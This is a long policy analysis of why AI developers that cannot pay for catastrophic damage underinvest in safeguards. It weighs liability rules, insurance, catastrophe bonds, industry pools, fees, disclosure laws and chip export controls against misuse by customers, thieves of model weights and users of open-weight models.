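The two totals are the same as long as the company can pay for all the damage. Once *D* exceeds *W*, the company counts only the fraction *W*/*D* of the expected harm, so it spends too little on care. Shavell points out that it may also take up activities it should avoid. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it has only $100 million to lose. The equivalent mistake for an AI developer is to release a model it should have withheld.

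How much this matters depends on the size of both the disaster and the company. The next table compares a large developer that could lose $400 billion with a small one that could lose $2 billion, assuming each would certainly have to pay. The estimate for Hurricane Katrina comes from Lawfare, and the estimate of COVID-19's cost to the United States comes from Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

| Damage | Share the large developer counts | Share the small developer counts |
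|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (about the size of NotPetya) | 100% | 20% |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | 100% | 1.6% |
| $5 trillion | 8% | 0.04% |
| $16 trillion (COVID-19 in the United States) | 2.5% | 0.01% |

A very large developer could pay for the damage from every computer attack on record, so the limit on what it can pay hardly matters for damage of that kind, but a start-up that gives its models away could not cover even a fairly ordinary disaster.

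A large company can also limit its liability by putting its riskiest model into a subsidiary. If the subsidiary had $1 billion of assets, and the courts respected the separation, the company could lose only that $1 billion.

### A $5 trillion attack

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a well-known example from Dean Ball, who proposed certifying developers in exchange for protection from lawsuits. Ball imagines that Anthropic releases a model and somebody uses it for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion at the time, so a suit for the full amount would bankrupt it and leave most of the damage unpaid. Ball concludes that a company has "little incentive" to prevent such a catastrophe if prevention is expensive today.

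Ball generally trusts markets. In his essay *2023*, he expects them to reward developers for alignment, meaning models that reliably follow good values, because customers won't hand important work to a model whose judgment they distrust. But he adds that malicious use might be catastrophic. In May 2026 he wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that neither markets nor tort liability deals well with many catastrophic risks, and that such risks often call for deliberate regulation.

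Baker agrees with Ball about the structure of the problem but thinks "little incentive" is too vague. He assumes that the company would be bankrupt after losing $400 billion, half its market value, because much of that value is goodwill that a disaster of this kind would destroy. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected loss to society is $500 million. The company's own expected loss is $40 million, which is a real reason to be careful but excludes the other $460 million.

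Baker also accounts for the first precautions usually reducing risk the most. His figures imply that about every $6 million of spending halves the remaining risk. The company would then spend $13.3 million, which lowers the chance of the attack to about 1 in 46,000 and leaves society with an expected loss of about $109 million. (Baker gives $122 million, apparently because he includes the company's spending.) The public would want the company to spend $35.2 million, which would lower society's expected loss to $8.7 million. By spending less than that, the company saves $21.9 million but adds about $100 million to society's expected loss.

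Baker considers whether companies may spend money less efficiently when a regulator requires it. If each dollar did only half as much good, a company following the same formula would have to spend about $59 million, and about $17 million of expected damage would remain. The total of $76 million is higher than the ideal, but still well below the $122 million that society bears when the company decides for itself how much to spend.

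#### Is the incentive little or merely too small?

Baker is right that Ball's phrase understates the incentive. Forty million dollars pays for many precautions, and a developer that thought the attack had a 1 in 100 chance would count an expected loss of $4 billion. But some safeguards cost far more than $40 million, and filters like Anthropic's could cost a large developer up to $500 million a year. With $400 billion to lose, a company would be willing to pay this only if the filters cut the yearly chance of ruin by at least 1 in 800. To prevent a $5 trillion disaster, the public would want the filters if they cut the yearly chance by at least 1 in 10,000. If the reduction falls between those two figures, a purely selfish company would switch off filters that are worth having.

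Anthropic does run its filters, so it either thinks the risk is higher than that or has other reasons to run them, such as its reputation, its staff and conscience.

Ball's phrase is literally true of precautions that make a disaster smaller without making it less likely. Suppose a developer could set up a system that traces an attack quickly and warns the next targets, reducing the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion. If the attack had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the system would be worth $400 million to society but nothing to the company, which would go bankrupt in either case.

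### Which liability rule copes better?

A shortage of assets weakens both strict liability and negligence, but Shavell shows that it usually weakens negligence less.

A precaution that cut the chance of the $5 trillion attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would prevent $450 million of expected damage. A strictly liable company with $400 billion to lose would pay up to $36 million for it, because the company would still have a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing everything. Under a negligence rule, the company would pay up to $40 million, because taking proper care would free it from liability altogether.

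Negligence's $4 million advantage is small, and it may disappear in court. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* argues that negligence doesn't always do better than strict liability when victims must prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. If a court could identify the one attack in ten that would have happened even with the precaution, and excused the company for it, skipping the precaution would cost the company an expected $36 million, the same as under strict liability.

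All these figures assume that the victims are sure to win. If they had a 3% chance, the $40 million would fall to about $1.2 million.

Neither rule has much effect on whether a developer releases a model at all. Suppose the developer has taken the precaution, so the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 and society's expected loss is $50 million. Releasing the model would earn the developer $20 million and bring everyone else benefits worth $10 million. Society's expected loss exceeds the total benefit of $30 million, but the careful developer counts none of that loss under negligence and only $4 million of it under strict liability, so it releases the model under both rules.

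This also weakens Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability would make developers withhold useful abilities. The objection is serious when a developer can afford to pay for the harm, such as a theft from a digital wallet. But a strictly liable developer would pay so little of the damage from a catastrophe that it would be more likely to release too much than too little.

Later economists found that judgment-proof companies can take too much care. The money a company spends on precautions comes out of assets that its victims would otherwise seize, so the victims in effect fund part of the precautions. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can't happen when care only makes the harm smaller. The effect also matters little for rare disasters, since at a 1 in 10,000 chance of bankruptcy it makes a dollar of precaution only about a hundredth of a cent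 cheaper.

### Damages for near misses

If a company can't pay for a catastrophe, a court could make it pay earlier, when the same careless conduct causes a smaller harm. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability, proposes punitive damages (payments beyond what the victim lost) that reflect the much larger risk a developer irresponsibly took. Even small incidents could then threaten the survival of a major AI company, according to *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Weil.

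With Baker's numbers, punitive damages have to make up for the $460 million of expected harm that the company ignores. Suppose the careless conduct has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $5 trillion attack and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a modest incident, such as a break-in at one hospital. If a court awarded $46 billion in punitive damages for the hospital incident, the company would expect to pay 1% of that, or $460 million. The company could survive that award, so the threat would be credible.

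The method fails if small incidents are rare. If the chance of the hospital incident were 1 in 1,000, the court would have to award $460 billion, more than the company has. The method works for this company only if a small incident is at least eleven or twelve times as likely as the catastrophe. That seems plausible for computer attacks, since criminals often test their tools on small targets. It is much less plausible for an engineered pandemic, which might come without any smaller outbreak traceable to the same model.

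Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and the award depends on that estimate. If the true chance of the $5 trillion attack were 1 in a million, the right award would be $460 million instead of $46 billion. American judges would resist awards this large even if the estimate were accurate. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and $46 billion is thousands of times what a break-in at one hospital would normally cost. Most states also reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness, so a legislature would probably have to write the new rule.

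Weil's proposal also conflicts with one version of Ball's. *Liability for Misuse of Models* reports that Ball considered protecting certified developers only from smaller claims, such as those over less than $500 million of property damage. Developers would remain liable for major disasters, but this protection would block suits over minor incidents, the only suits in which Weil's punitive damages might work.

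### Compulsory insurance

A company that could never pay $5 trillion in damages could easily pay a yearly insurance premium of $500 million, but it has no wish to. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay for all the harm it might cause, so most of the premium would protect other people against losses the company would never have borne. Those losses account for seven-tenths of the premium for full cover in Shavell's example and 92% in Baker's.

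So the government would have to make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. Shavell finds that the effect then depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the company is. If it can, and sets the premium accordingly, the company pays for the full risk it creates and takes the right amount of care. If it can't, the company may become more careless than it was without insurance, because it no longer stands to lose its own assets. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. Once insured, the utility may decide against extra safety inspections or better staff training if neither would lower its premium. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently out of a similar fear.

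Insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* cites boilers, buildings and cars as cases where insurers encourage safety by requiring inspections and charging more for higher risks. An AI insurer could probably confirm that a developer's filters are running and that its model weights are stored on secure servers. It would have much more trouble judging whether a reviewer properly investigated a flagged account, or whether an executive overruled a warning. Insurance is therefore more likely to reduce the risk of theft than the risk of serving a customer who means harm.

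An insurer also needs past claims to learn which precautions reduce losses. If thousands of companies suffer break-ins every year, it can compare those that took a precaution with those that didn't. It can't do this for a disaster that has never happened, so it has to guess which precautions deserve a discount. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) calls the lack of historical data the core challenge of insuring AI, and notes that some writers consider even ordinary cyber insurance immature after two decades.

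Insurers are still working out which AI risks they cover. Josephine Wolff, who studies cyber insurance, told EconoFact (2026) that AI will affect nearly every kind of risk that companies now insure. She called it a huge open question whether a trucking company's existing liability insurance could cover self-driving trucks. Some large insurers have adopted AI exclusions, which put some pressure on developers because a cautious customer may not buy a product that its insurer won't cover. But this pressure falls equally on careful and careless developers.

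Even a willing insurer has limited assets. A $20 billion policy would be very large, but against the $5 trillion attack it would raise the amount at stake only from $400 billion to $420 billion. If the odds of that attack were 1 in 10,000 each year, the fair premium for covering it would be $2 million a year, too little to pay for many inspectors.

#### A government backstop

A government can pay for more damage than a developer can. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which requires certain private insurers to offer businesses cover against terrorism. The insurers pay the first part of any claims, and the federal government pays most of the rest once losses pass a threshold. Carpenter and colleagues point out that people considered terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, but a thriving industry insures it today.

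Carpenter and colleagues are mainly interested in a yearly exercise within the federal terrorism insurance program. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane and blow it up over data centres in Virginia, and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. The program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI catastrophes, which would give insurers loss estimates to use in place of past claims.

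The exercise would be cheap and probably useful, but besides an estimate of the damage, an insurer needs to know how likely the attack is and how much a given safeguard reduces that chance. The terrorism exercise doesn't measure either. It also deals with smaller losses. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion, about a twentieth of Ball's example. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off other catastrophes.

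The backstop is a poor model for making developers careful. Any money the government recovers comes from a surcharge on commercial insurance in general. If an AI version worked the same way, a furniture shop would help pay for an attack that a careless developer had made possible. Victims would get compensation, but the developer would have no more reason to be careful than before.

### Catastrophe bonds

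Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money and receive interest, but if the specified disaster happens, some or all of their money goes to the insurer. AI Frontiers proposes similar bonds for extreme AI risk.

Investors would have a strong reason to study a developer's safeguards, because their own money would depend on them. Suppose a developer had to sell $10 billion of such bonds. If investors put the yearly chance of disaster at 1%, they would want at least $100 million a year on top of normal interest. A rival with worse safeguards and a 2% chance would have to pay $200 million. The careful developer would save $100 million a year, and everyone could see from the bonds' prices which company investors trusted more.

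The bonds give a much weaker incentive to prevent a rare disaster. At Baker's odds of 1 in 10,000, the extra interest on $10 billion of bonds would be about $1 million a year. A precaution that made the disaster ten times less likely would save the developer $900,000 a year but be worth $450 million a year to society. To give the developer the right incentive, the bonds would have to cover most of the $5 trillion, and no group of investors could put up that much.

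Like insurers, investors would lack data, so their prices might reflect fashion more than safety. The contract must also define the disaster exactly. A hurricane bond can refer to measured wind speed, but people might argue for years about whether an AI model caused a blackout and whose model it was.

### Making developers pay for each other

Under a proposal published by Lawfare, if a frontier developer went bankrupt after causing a catastrophe, its competitors would share the damages it couldn't pay. The proposal is based on American state guaranty associations, in which the remaining insurers cover the claims of an insurer that has failed.

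Suppose five developers could each lose $400 billion if one of them caused a disaster. Together they could pay $2 trillion of the $5 trillion in damage. At odds of 1 in 10,000, the industry's expected loss would be $200 million instead of $40 million. The developer that might cause the disaster would still count only its own $40 million. Its four competitors would bear the other $160 million, so they would want to inspect its safeguards.

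The proposal depends on those competitors being able to check each other's precautions. They know more about frontier models than any insurer or official, and they would notice a precaution that another developer had skipped. American nuclear operators set up a body in 1979 to inspect each other's plants, after the accident at Three Mile Island showed that one operator's failure could hurt them all. But AI developers compete for customers, which nuclear operators mostly don't, so each would hesitate to show its rivals how its models work. Competition authorities might also object if four companies could jointly restrain a fifth.

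Without effective inspections, the scheme would mainly penalize careful developers. They would owe money for a reckless developer's failures, and could reduce the danger only by persuading that developer to change. The pool might also be smaller than it looks, because investors would probably pull out of the whole industry after a $5 trillion attack, and shares worth $400 billion the week before would raise far less.

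### A nuclear-style pool

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addresses the same problem for American nuclear power. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a common pool, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The law caps the industry's liability at the sum of the insurance and the pool, and Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that.

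The act guarantees victims some money without a long dispute over fault, and it gives operators a shared interest in safety. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, since it writes the judgment-proof problem into law by exempting the industry from paying for damage above a certain amount. A cap for AI would have the same defect unless developers paid in advance for damage above it.

Trout (2024) proposes a government program that would charge developers a fee for each training run, based on its risk. Developers would be strictly liable for AI disasters, and nobody else would be liable. Anyone who trained a model above a certain size would have to take part. The size threshold would be set in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in technique.

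In principle, such a fee could fully correct the developer's incentive, even though nobody could pay $5 trillion. With Baker's numbers, the fair fee for the damage above $400 billion would be $460 million. The precaution that makes the attack ten times less likely would cut the fee to $46 million, saving the developer $414 million. That precaution was already worth $36 million to a strictly liable company, so the developer would now be willing to pay up to $450 million for it, which equals its value to society.

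This works only if the fee falls when the developer is careful. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, which officials can measure much more easily than they can judge safeguards. But two developers that used the same computing power would then pay the same fee, even if only one screened its customers. Such a fee would discourage developers from training very large models but wouldn't reward them for guarding those models, so the precaution would still be worth only $36 million to the developer.

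A government agency might learn to price safeguards better over time, and it would at least have no profit to protect. But developers who wanted lower fees and politicians who wanted faster growth would put pressure on it.

### Deeper pockets

One of the blunter remedies Shavell considers is to bar companies from a dangerous business unless they own enough to pay for the harm they might do (see also Shavell 2005). A requirement to cover a $5 trillion attack would exclude every AI developer. A lower threshold of, say, $100 billion would still exclude start-ups and universities, however careful they were. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is $100,000. A company willing to pay $100,000 ought to be able to run the plant, but a requirement to own $2 million would stop it if it owned less.

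Another remedy is to extend liability to a richer party that can control the company. A parent company could be made liable for its subsidiary, so that it couldn't avoid paying for damage by putting a risky model into a small subsidiary. In AI, the same approach might extend liability to a developer's largest investors or the cloud company that runs its models. They would then have a reason to ask about safeguards before supplying money or computers. But a large enough disaster would cause more damage than any of them could pay for, and an investor who merely holds shares has little say in how a developer screens its customers.

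The threat of prison doesn't depend on a company's assets. Shavell notes that it might deter people who have too little money to lose, though he stresses that punishing criminals is costly for society. An executive who knowingly ignored a grave danger might fear prison more than bankruptcy.

RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes an expert panel that considered 11 categories of legal and policy measures of this kind in January and February 2025. The experts were mostly pessimistic about whether the measures were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical with each of the three rounds. They gave their answers more than a year before Mythos Preview changed the debate in Washington, so the politics may have become more favourable since.

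### What would reach a theft or an open release

Most of these proposals assume a company that sells a service, stays in business and can change its behaviour later. Those assumptions don't hold for a stolen copy or a downloaded model.

| Remedy | Stolen weights | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for near misses | Only if victims trace a smaller attack to the stolen copy | Only if victims can identify the model |
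| Compulsory insurance | Yes, but only where the developer is liable for the theft | Hard, because the copies outlast any yearly policy |
| Catastrophe bonds | Yes, if the contract covers any AI disaster | Yes, on the same condition |
| Shared liability | Only if the developer is a member and is liable | The same |
| Fee before training or release | Yes, if the fee depends on security | Yes, for developers within the country's reach |

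The damages Weil proposes would not apply to some of the most instructive near misses. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview revealed a weakness that a more dangerous group could have used, but they injured nobody, so nobody had a reason to sue. An insurer could still have raised Anthropic's premium after the incident.

Insurance may do more to prevent theft than to block any other route to a dangerous capability, because inspectors can already check a developer's security against RAND's security levels, and locked-down hardware is hard to fake. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a series of expert discussions about AI and cyber risk. Participants feared that security at many frontier companies still resembled that of a university or a start-up. They considered the theft of model weights a strategic danger to countries, and they identified misaligned incentives and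 liability structures as a gap in AI governance.

An insurer charges only for what its customer might have to pay. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights despite reasonable security, a court applying a negligence standard will probably not hold the developer liable, so the insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to demand better protection. The premium would reflect the most dangerous thefts only if the law made developers strictly liable for them, as Trout proposes, or if the government charged its own fee.

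An open release needs a payment in advance, because the developer might go bankrupt or stop paying insurance premiums while people went on using its model for years. The company would face the fee while it could still decide to keep the weights. But a developer that gives its model away has little revenue to pay it with. A fee large enough to cover the damage a very capable model might do would prevent many releases, including some that help defenders more than attackers. An American fee also wouldn't bind Moonshot in Beijing, whose models Americans could still download.

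## Public rules and defences outside the AI market

If developers spend too little on safeguards because strangers bear most of the harm, a government can order them to spend more. But officials often know less than developers about which safeguards work, and a badly designed rule burdens honest users without stopping attackers. A good way to judge a rule is to ask what it would do about a customer who lies about their purpose, a thief who copies a model's weights, and someone who downloads a capable open-weight model from a foreign developer.

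Rules have an advantage over lawsuits because a regulator can fine a developer for missing safeguards before anyone gets hurt. This gives the developer a reason to add them even if it could never pay for a disaster.

### Disclosure and audit laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer of such a model whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects unreleased weights. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting and creates an oversight office in the state's Department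 of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315, which the state also enforces itself, adds yearly outside audits from 2028.

These laws mainly hold developers to their own promises, which makes it harder to advertise strict safeguards and quietly neglect them. But a developer can still weaken its promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause development. SB 53 was already in force then, but it only requires a developer to publish and justify such a change. The fines are also small compared with the cost of some safeguards, since filters like Anthropic's could cost a large developer up to $500 million a year.

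The laws leave customer checks to the developer. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. A developer could therefore discover that a foreign government had copied its best model and apparently have no duty under SB 53 to report it. California's attorney general can also do little to enforce the law against a Chinese company that gives its models away.

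The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model adequately secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is much more than the filters cost.

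The duty to reduce risks comes closest to covering what the market leaves out, but the Act doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. A voluntary code of practice adds some detail. Developers that sign it agree to protect their weights against insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. The code doesn't clearly require them to keep out foreign intelligence services.

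The EU AI Act excuses open-weight developers from some paperwork, but not from the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission could therefore order a dangerous foreign model off the European market. The order would stop honest companies from using the model, but criminals would keep the copies they already had.

### The Frontier Act and the White House accord

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The leading proposal is the Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill would place more duties on larger developers. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to publish a report on it and disclose critical incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of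 AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. The very largest would have to hire a government-licensed verifier who could access their unredacted records at any time.

The bill would fix two weaknesses of the state laws. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so developers couldn't promise less. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million, which is in the same range as the cost of the filters.

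Any theft of weights would count as a critical incident, even if it injured no one, so the government would no longer depend on voluntary answers to letters like Ro Khanna's. The definition might still not cover the outsiders' access to Mythos Preview, because they used the model but aren't known to have reached its weights.

The bill is vaguer about dishonest customers. The summary mentions no identity checks, so screening would depend on the minimum requirements and on what the verifiers considered adequate. The bill also counts a model's help with a biological or cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Once an open-weight model offers the same help, the developer of a hosted model could argue that its own model's help no longer counts, and progress in open models would then gradually weaken the rules for hosted ones.

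The Frontier Act is far from becoming law. By early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) had recorded no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting the bill and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. The July version would have blocked new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

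The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill but not to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

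Trump prefers the accord he signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). A government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is following up on it. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

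The controls announced so far are meant to catch models that enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". They are a sensible response to the summer's accidents, but they are not aimed at a model that breaks into a hospital because a customer told it to. A good auditor might also notice weak customer checks or poorly guarded weights, if the developer asked it to look for them. No Chinese developer signed the accord, and no law punishes a company that breaks it.

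### Security standards and government contracts

No American law seems to require a developer to reach a particular RAND security level. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which would have controlled exports of some model weights and considered a foreign buyer's security before allowing chip sales. The government never enforced the rule and formally repealed most of it on 19 November 2026, including the export classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal makes little direct difference to a thief, who is breaking the law anyway, but it removed one way to make foreign data centres protect the weights they hold.

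A compulsory security standard could do more against theft than most other rules. In the earlier hypothetical example, a selfish developer spent $0.5 billion to protect its weights when the public would have wanted it to spend $4.5 billion. A standard could require all developers to make up the difference at the same time, so none would fall behind its domestic rivals by complying. Inspectors could also check compliance fairly easily.

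A law can't require protection that nobody knows how to build, and in 2024 RAND thought nobody knew how to build SL5. A detailed standard may also go out of date as attackers get better models. Legislators could require SL3 or SL4 soon and pay for research into SL5, which no single developer has enough reason to fund.

Government agencies could get some of the protection a new law would give by refusing to buy from developers with poor security. The agency that signs a contract enforces it, and can end it if the developer breaks the terms. Those terms would have to protect every copy of a model's weights, because the copies are identical and a thief could steal one from another data centre if only the government's copy were guarded.

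The size of the contract limits what an agency can demand. A developer won't spend $10 billion a year on SL5 to keep a contract worth $1 billion, and a developer that doesn't sell to the government can ignore the agency's terms. Agencies can also use their bargaining power to loosen safeguards, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

### Chips and rented computers

Most people who wanted to run a large stolen or downloaded model would have to rent computers, so governments could make cloud companies check their customers. The United States took a step in this direction in November 2026, but with a different target.

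American rules already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how those companies could apparently still rent time on the same chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in certain countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rule. It expects suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

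The rule applies only above a threshold that TechCrunch estimates at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running a model takes far fewer. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes and an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 16 chips in two ordinary servers could hold the model with room to spare. The threshold is more than forty times that number. A hacker could also avoid the rule by renting through a front company in Europe, because the rule depends on where a customer is headquartered, not on what the customer is doing. The rule may slow down foreign developers that train models, but it will hardly affect people who misuse them.

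A lower threshold would catch more attackers but also many ordinary businesses, and the cloud company would face the same difficulty as an AI developer trying to find a hundred attackers among ten million accounts. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it seems not to have issued a final rule. Such checks would at least give investigators a name to start from after an attack.

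#### What chip controls can and can't do

Export controls on chips are the only rules considered here that reduce the supply of capable foreign models, and Congress may soon tighten them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that by early December, leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three measures to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. According to the Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to countries such as China, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making equipment.

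The existing chip controls have a mixed record. While they were in force, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and the much stronger K3.1 Pro. Nvidia's Jensen Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had reached China. But nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so these failures don't prove that the controls achieve nothing. Moonshot's shortage of computing power in July suggests that chips are a constraint.

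Opponents argue that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, its Chinese competitor, a protected home market in which to improve. If they are right, the controls gain a few years but make later controls less effective. The November rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power.

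### Keeping attackers out or preparing for them

Some experts think it is a mistake to concentrate on who can use capable models. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, Rescorla (2026) concludes that it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI. Safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but attackers keep looking for ways around them and developers have to keep improving them. Open-weight models lose little ability when users strip out the safeguards, and uncensored versions of popular ones are already easy to find. At best, Rescorla argues, well-funded attackers will have to supply their own computers and accept results slightly behind the frontier. He wants governments to focus instead on the harm that people do with AI.

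Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), mainly because a model lacks the context of a request. An email provider that sees the same message going to thousands of strangers is more likely to recognise fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments can restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, and think that trying would make society more fragile by leaving it dependent on a few companies. They would rather strengthen defences that work regardless of the attacker's tools.

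This approach has a practical advantage over any rule for developers, because repairing a flaw in a hospital's software protects the hospital equally against a dishonest customer, a thief with stolen weights and someone who downloaded a Chinese model.

But the two works disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic that it will help defenders, who can search their own software for flaws before attackers do. Rescorla thinks that AI currently favours attackers and may continue to for some time. Surnow supports this view with a figure in *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which reports that the time between the announcement of a flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. An organisation that installs repairs once a month would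 be exposed for weeks.

Rescorla describes attackers as "slightly behind", which is also a reason to keep safeguards, because without them attackers would not be behind at all. Downstream work determines whether anyone benefits from that delay.

Relying on downstream defences makes less sense in biology, because vaccines take so long. The most promising defence there is probably at an earlier physical step, when a customer orders DNA. The companies that make it can check what the customer wants and who the customer is, and this works whichever AI model the customer consulted. A group that can make its own DNA would avoid the check, but few amateurs can do that.

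Early access, as in Project Glasswing, is meant to help defenders make good use of the delay. But Surnow finds that even after Anthropic expanded the programme, access remained largely limited to multinationals. Small and foreign companies may therefore suffer the heaviest losses. She suggests that AI companies, or third parties they trust, scan other organisations' networks for flaws without giving those organisations the model.

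### Does the market for defence work better?

A company that might be hacked has a stronger reason to pay for protection than an AI developer has to protect strangers, because the company bears much of the loss itself. Surnow lists what one data breach cost Equifax, a credit agency: $221.5 million in the short term, $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements, and at least $1 billion for court-ordered security improvements. But the law was responsible for most of this cost, since the settlements and court-ordered improvements made up nearly nine-tenths of the total.

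Potential victims of hacking also underinvest in security, because a break-in often hurts their customers and suppliers too. Suppose a payroll company would lose $2 million from an attack and its clients would lose another $8 million. Spending $300,000 a year on security would cut the yearly chance of an attack from 10% to 2%. That would prevent $800,000 of expected damage a year, but only $160,000 of it would be the company's own, so a company that considered only its own losses wouldn't pay.

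The payroll company still bears 20% of the loss, compared with the 1% assumed for an AI developer that sells to a doubtful customer, so it would buy any protection that cost up to a fifth of the damage it prevented. The market for defence therefore probably fails less badly than the market for AI safeguards, at least where companies can afford protection and know what to buy. Many small companies can't afford it and don't know what to buy.

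Software makers are further from the harm. SolarWinds was not held liable for a major attack that its software spread in 2020. Surnow thinks the government should decide whether companies must be held responsible for insecure software. The European Union has chosen direct rules through its Cyber Resilience Act, which will require makers of most connected products to build in security and repair flaws from December 2027.

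When one organisation improves its security, a hacker looking for easy money may simply attack another. Repairing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs the repair, but no single user has much reason to pay for it. Public money would probably do the most good if spent on these repairs and on protecting small hospitals and water companies that can't afford security staff.

The table summarises how much each measure might hinder the three attackers. The ratings are rough judgements.

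| Measure | Dishonest customer | Thief of weights | User of a foreign open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State disclosure and audit laws | A little | A little | Hardly at all |
| EU AI Act | Moderately | Moderately | A little |
| Frontier Act, if it passes | Moderately | Moderately | A little |
| White House accord | A little | A little | Not at all |
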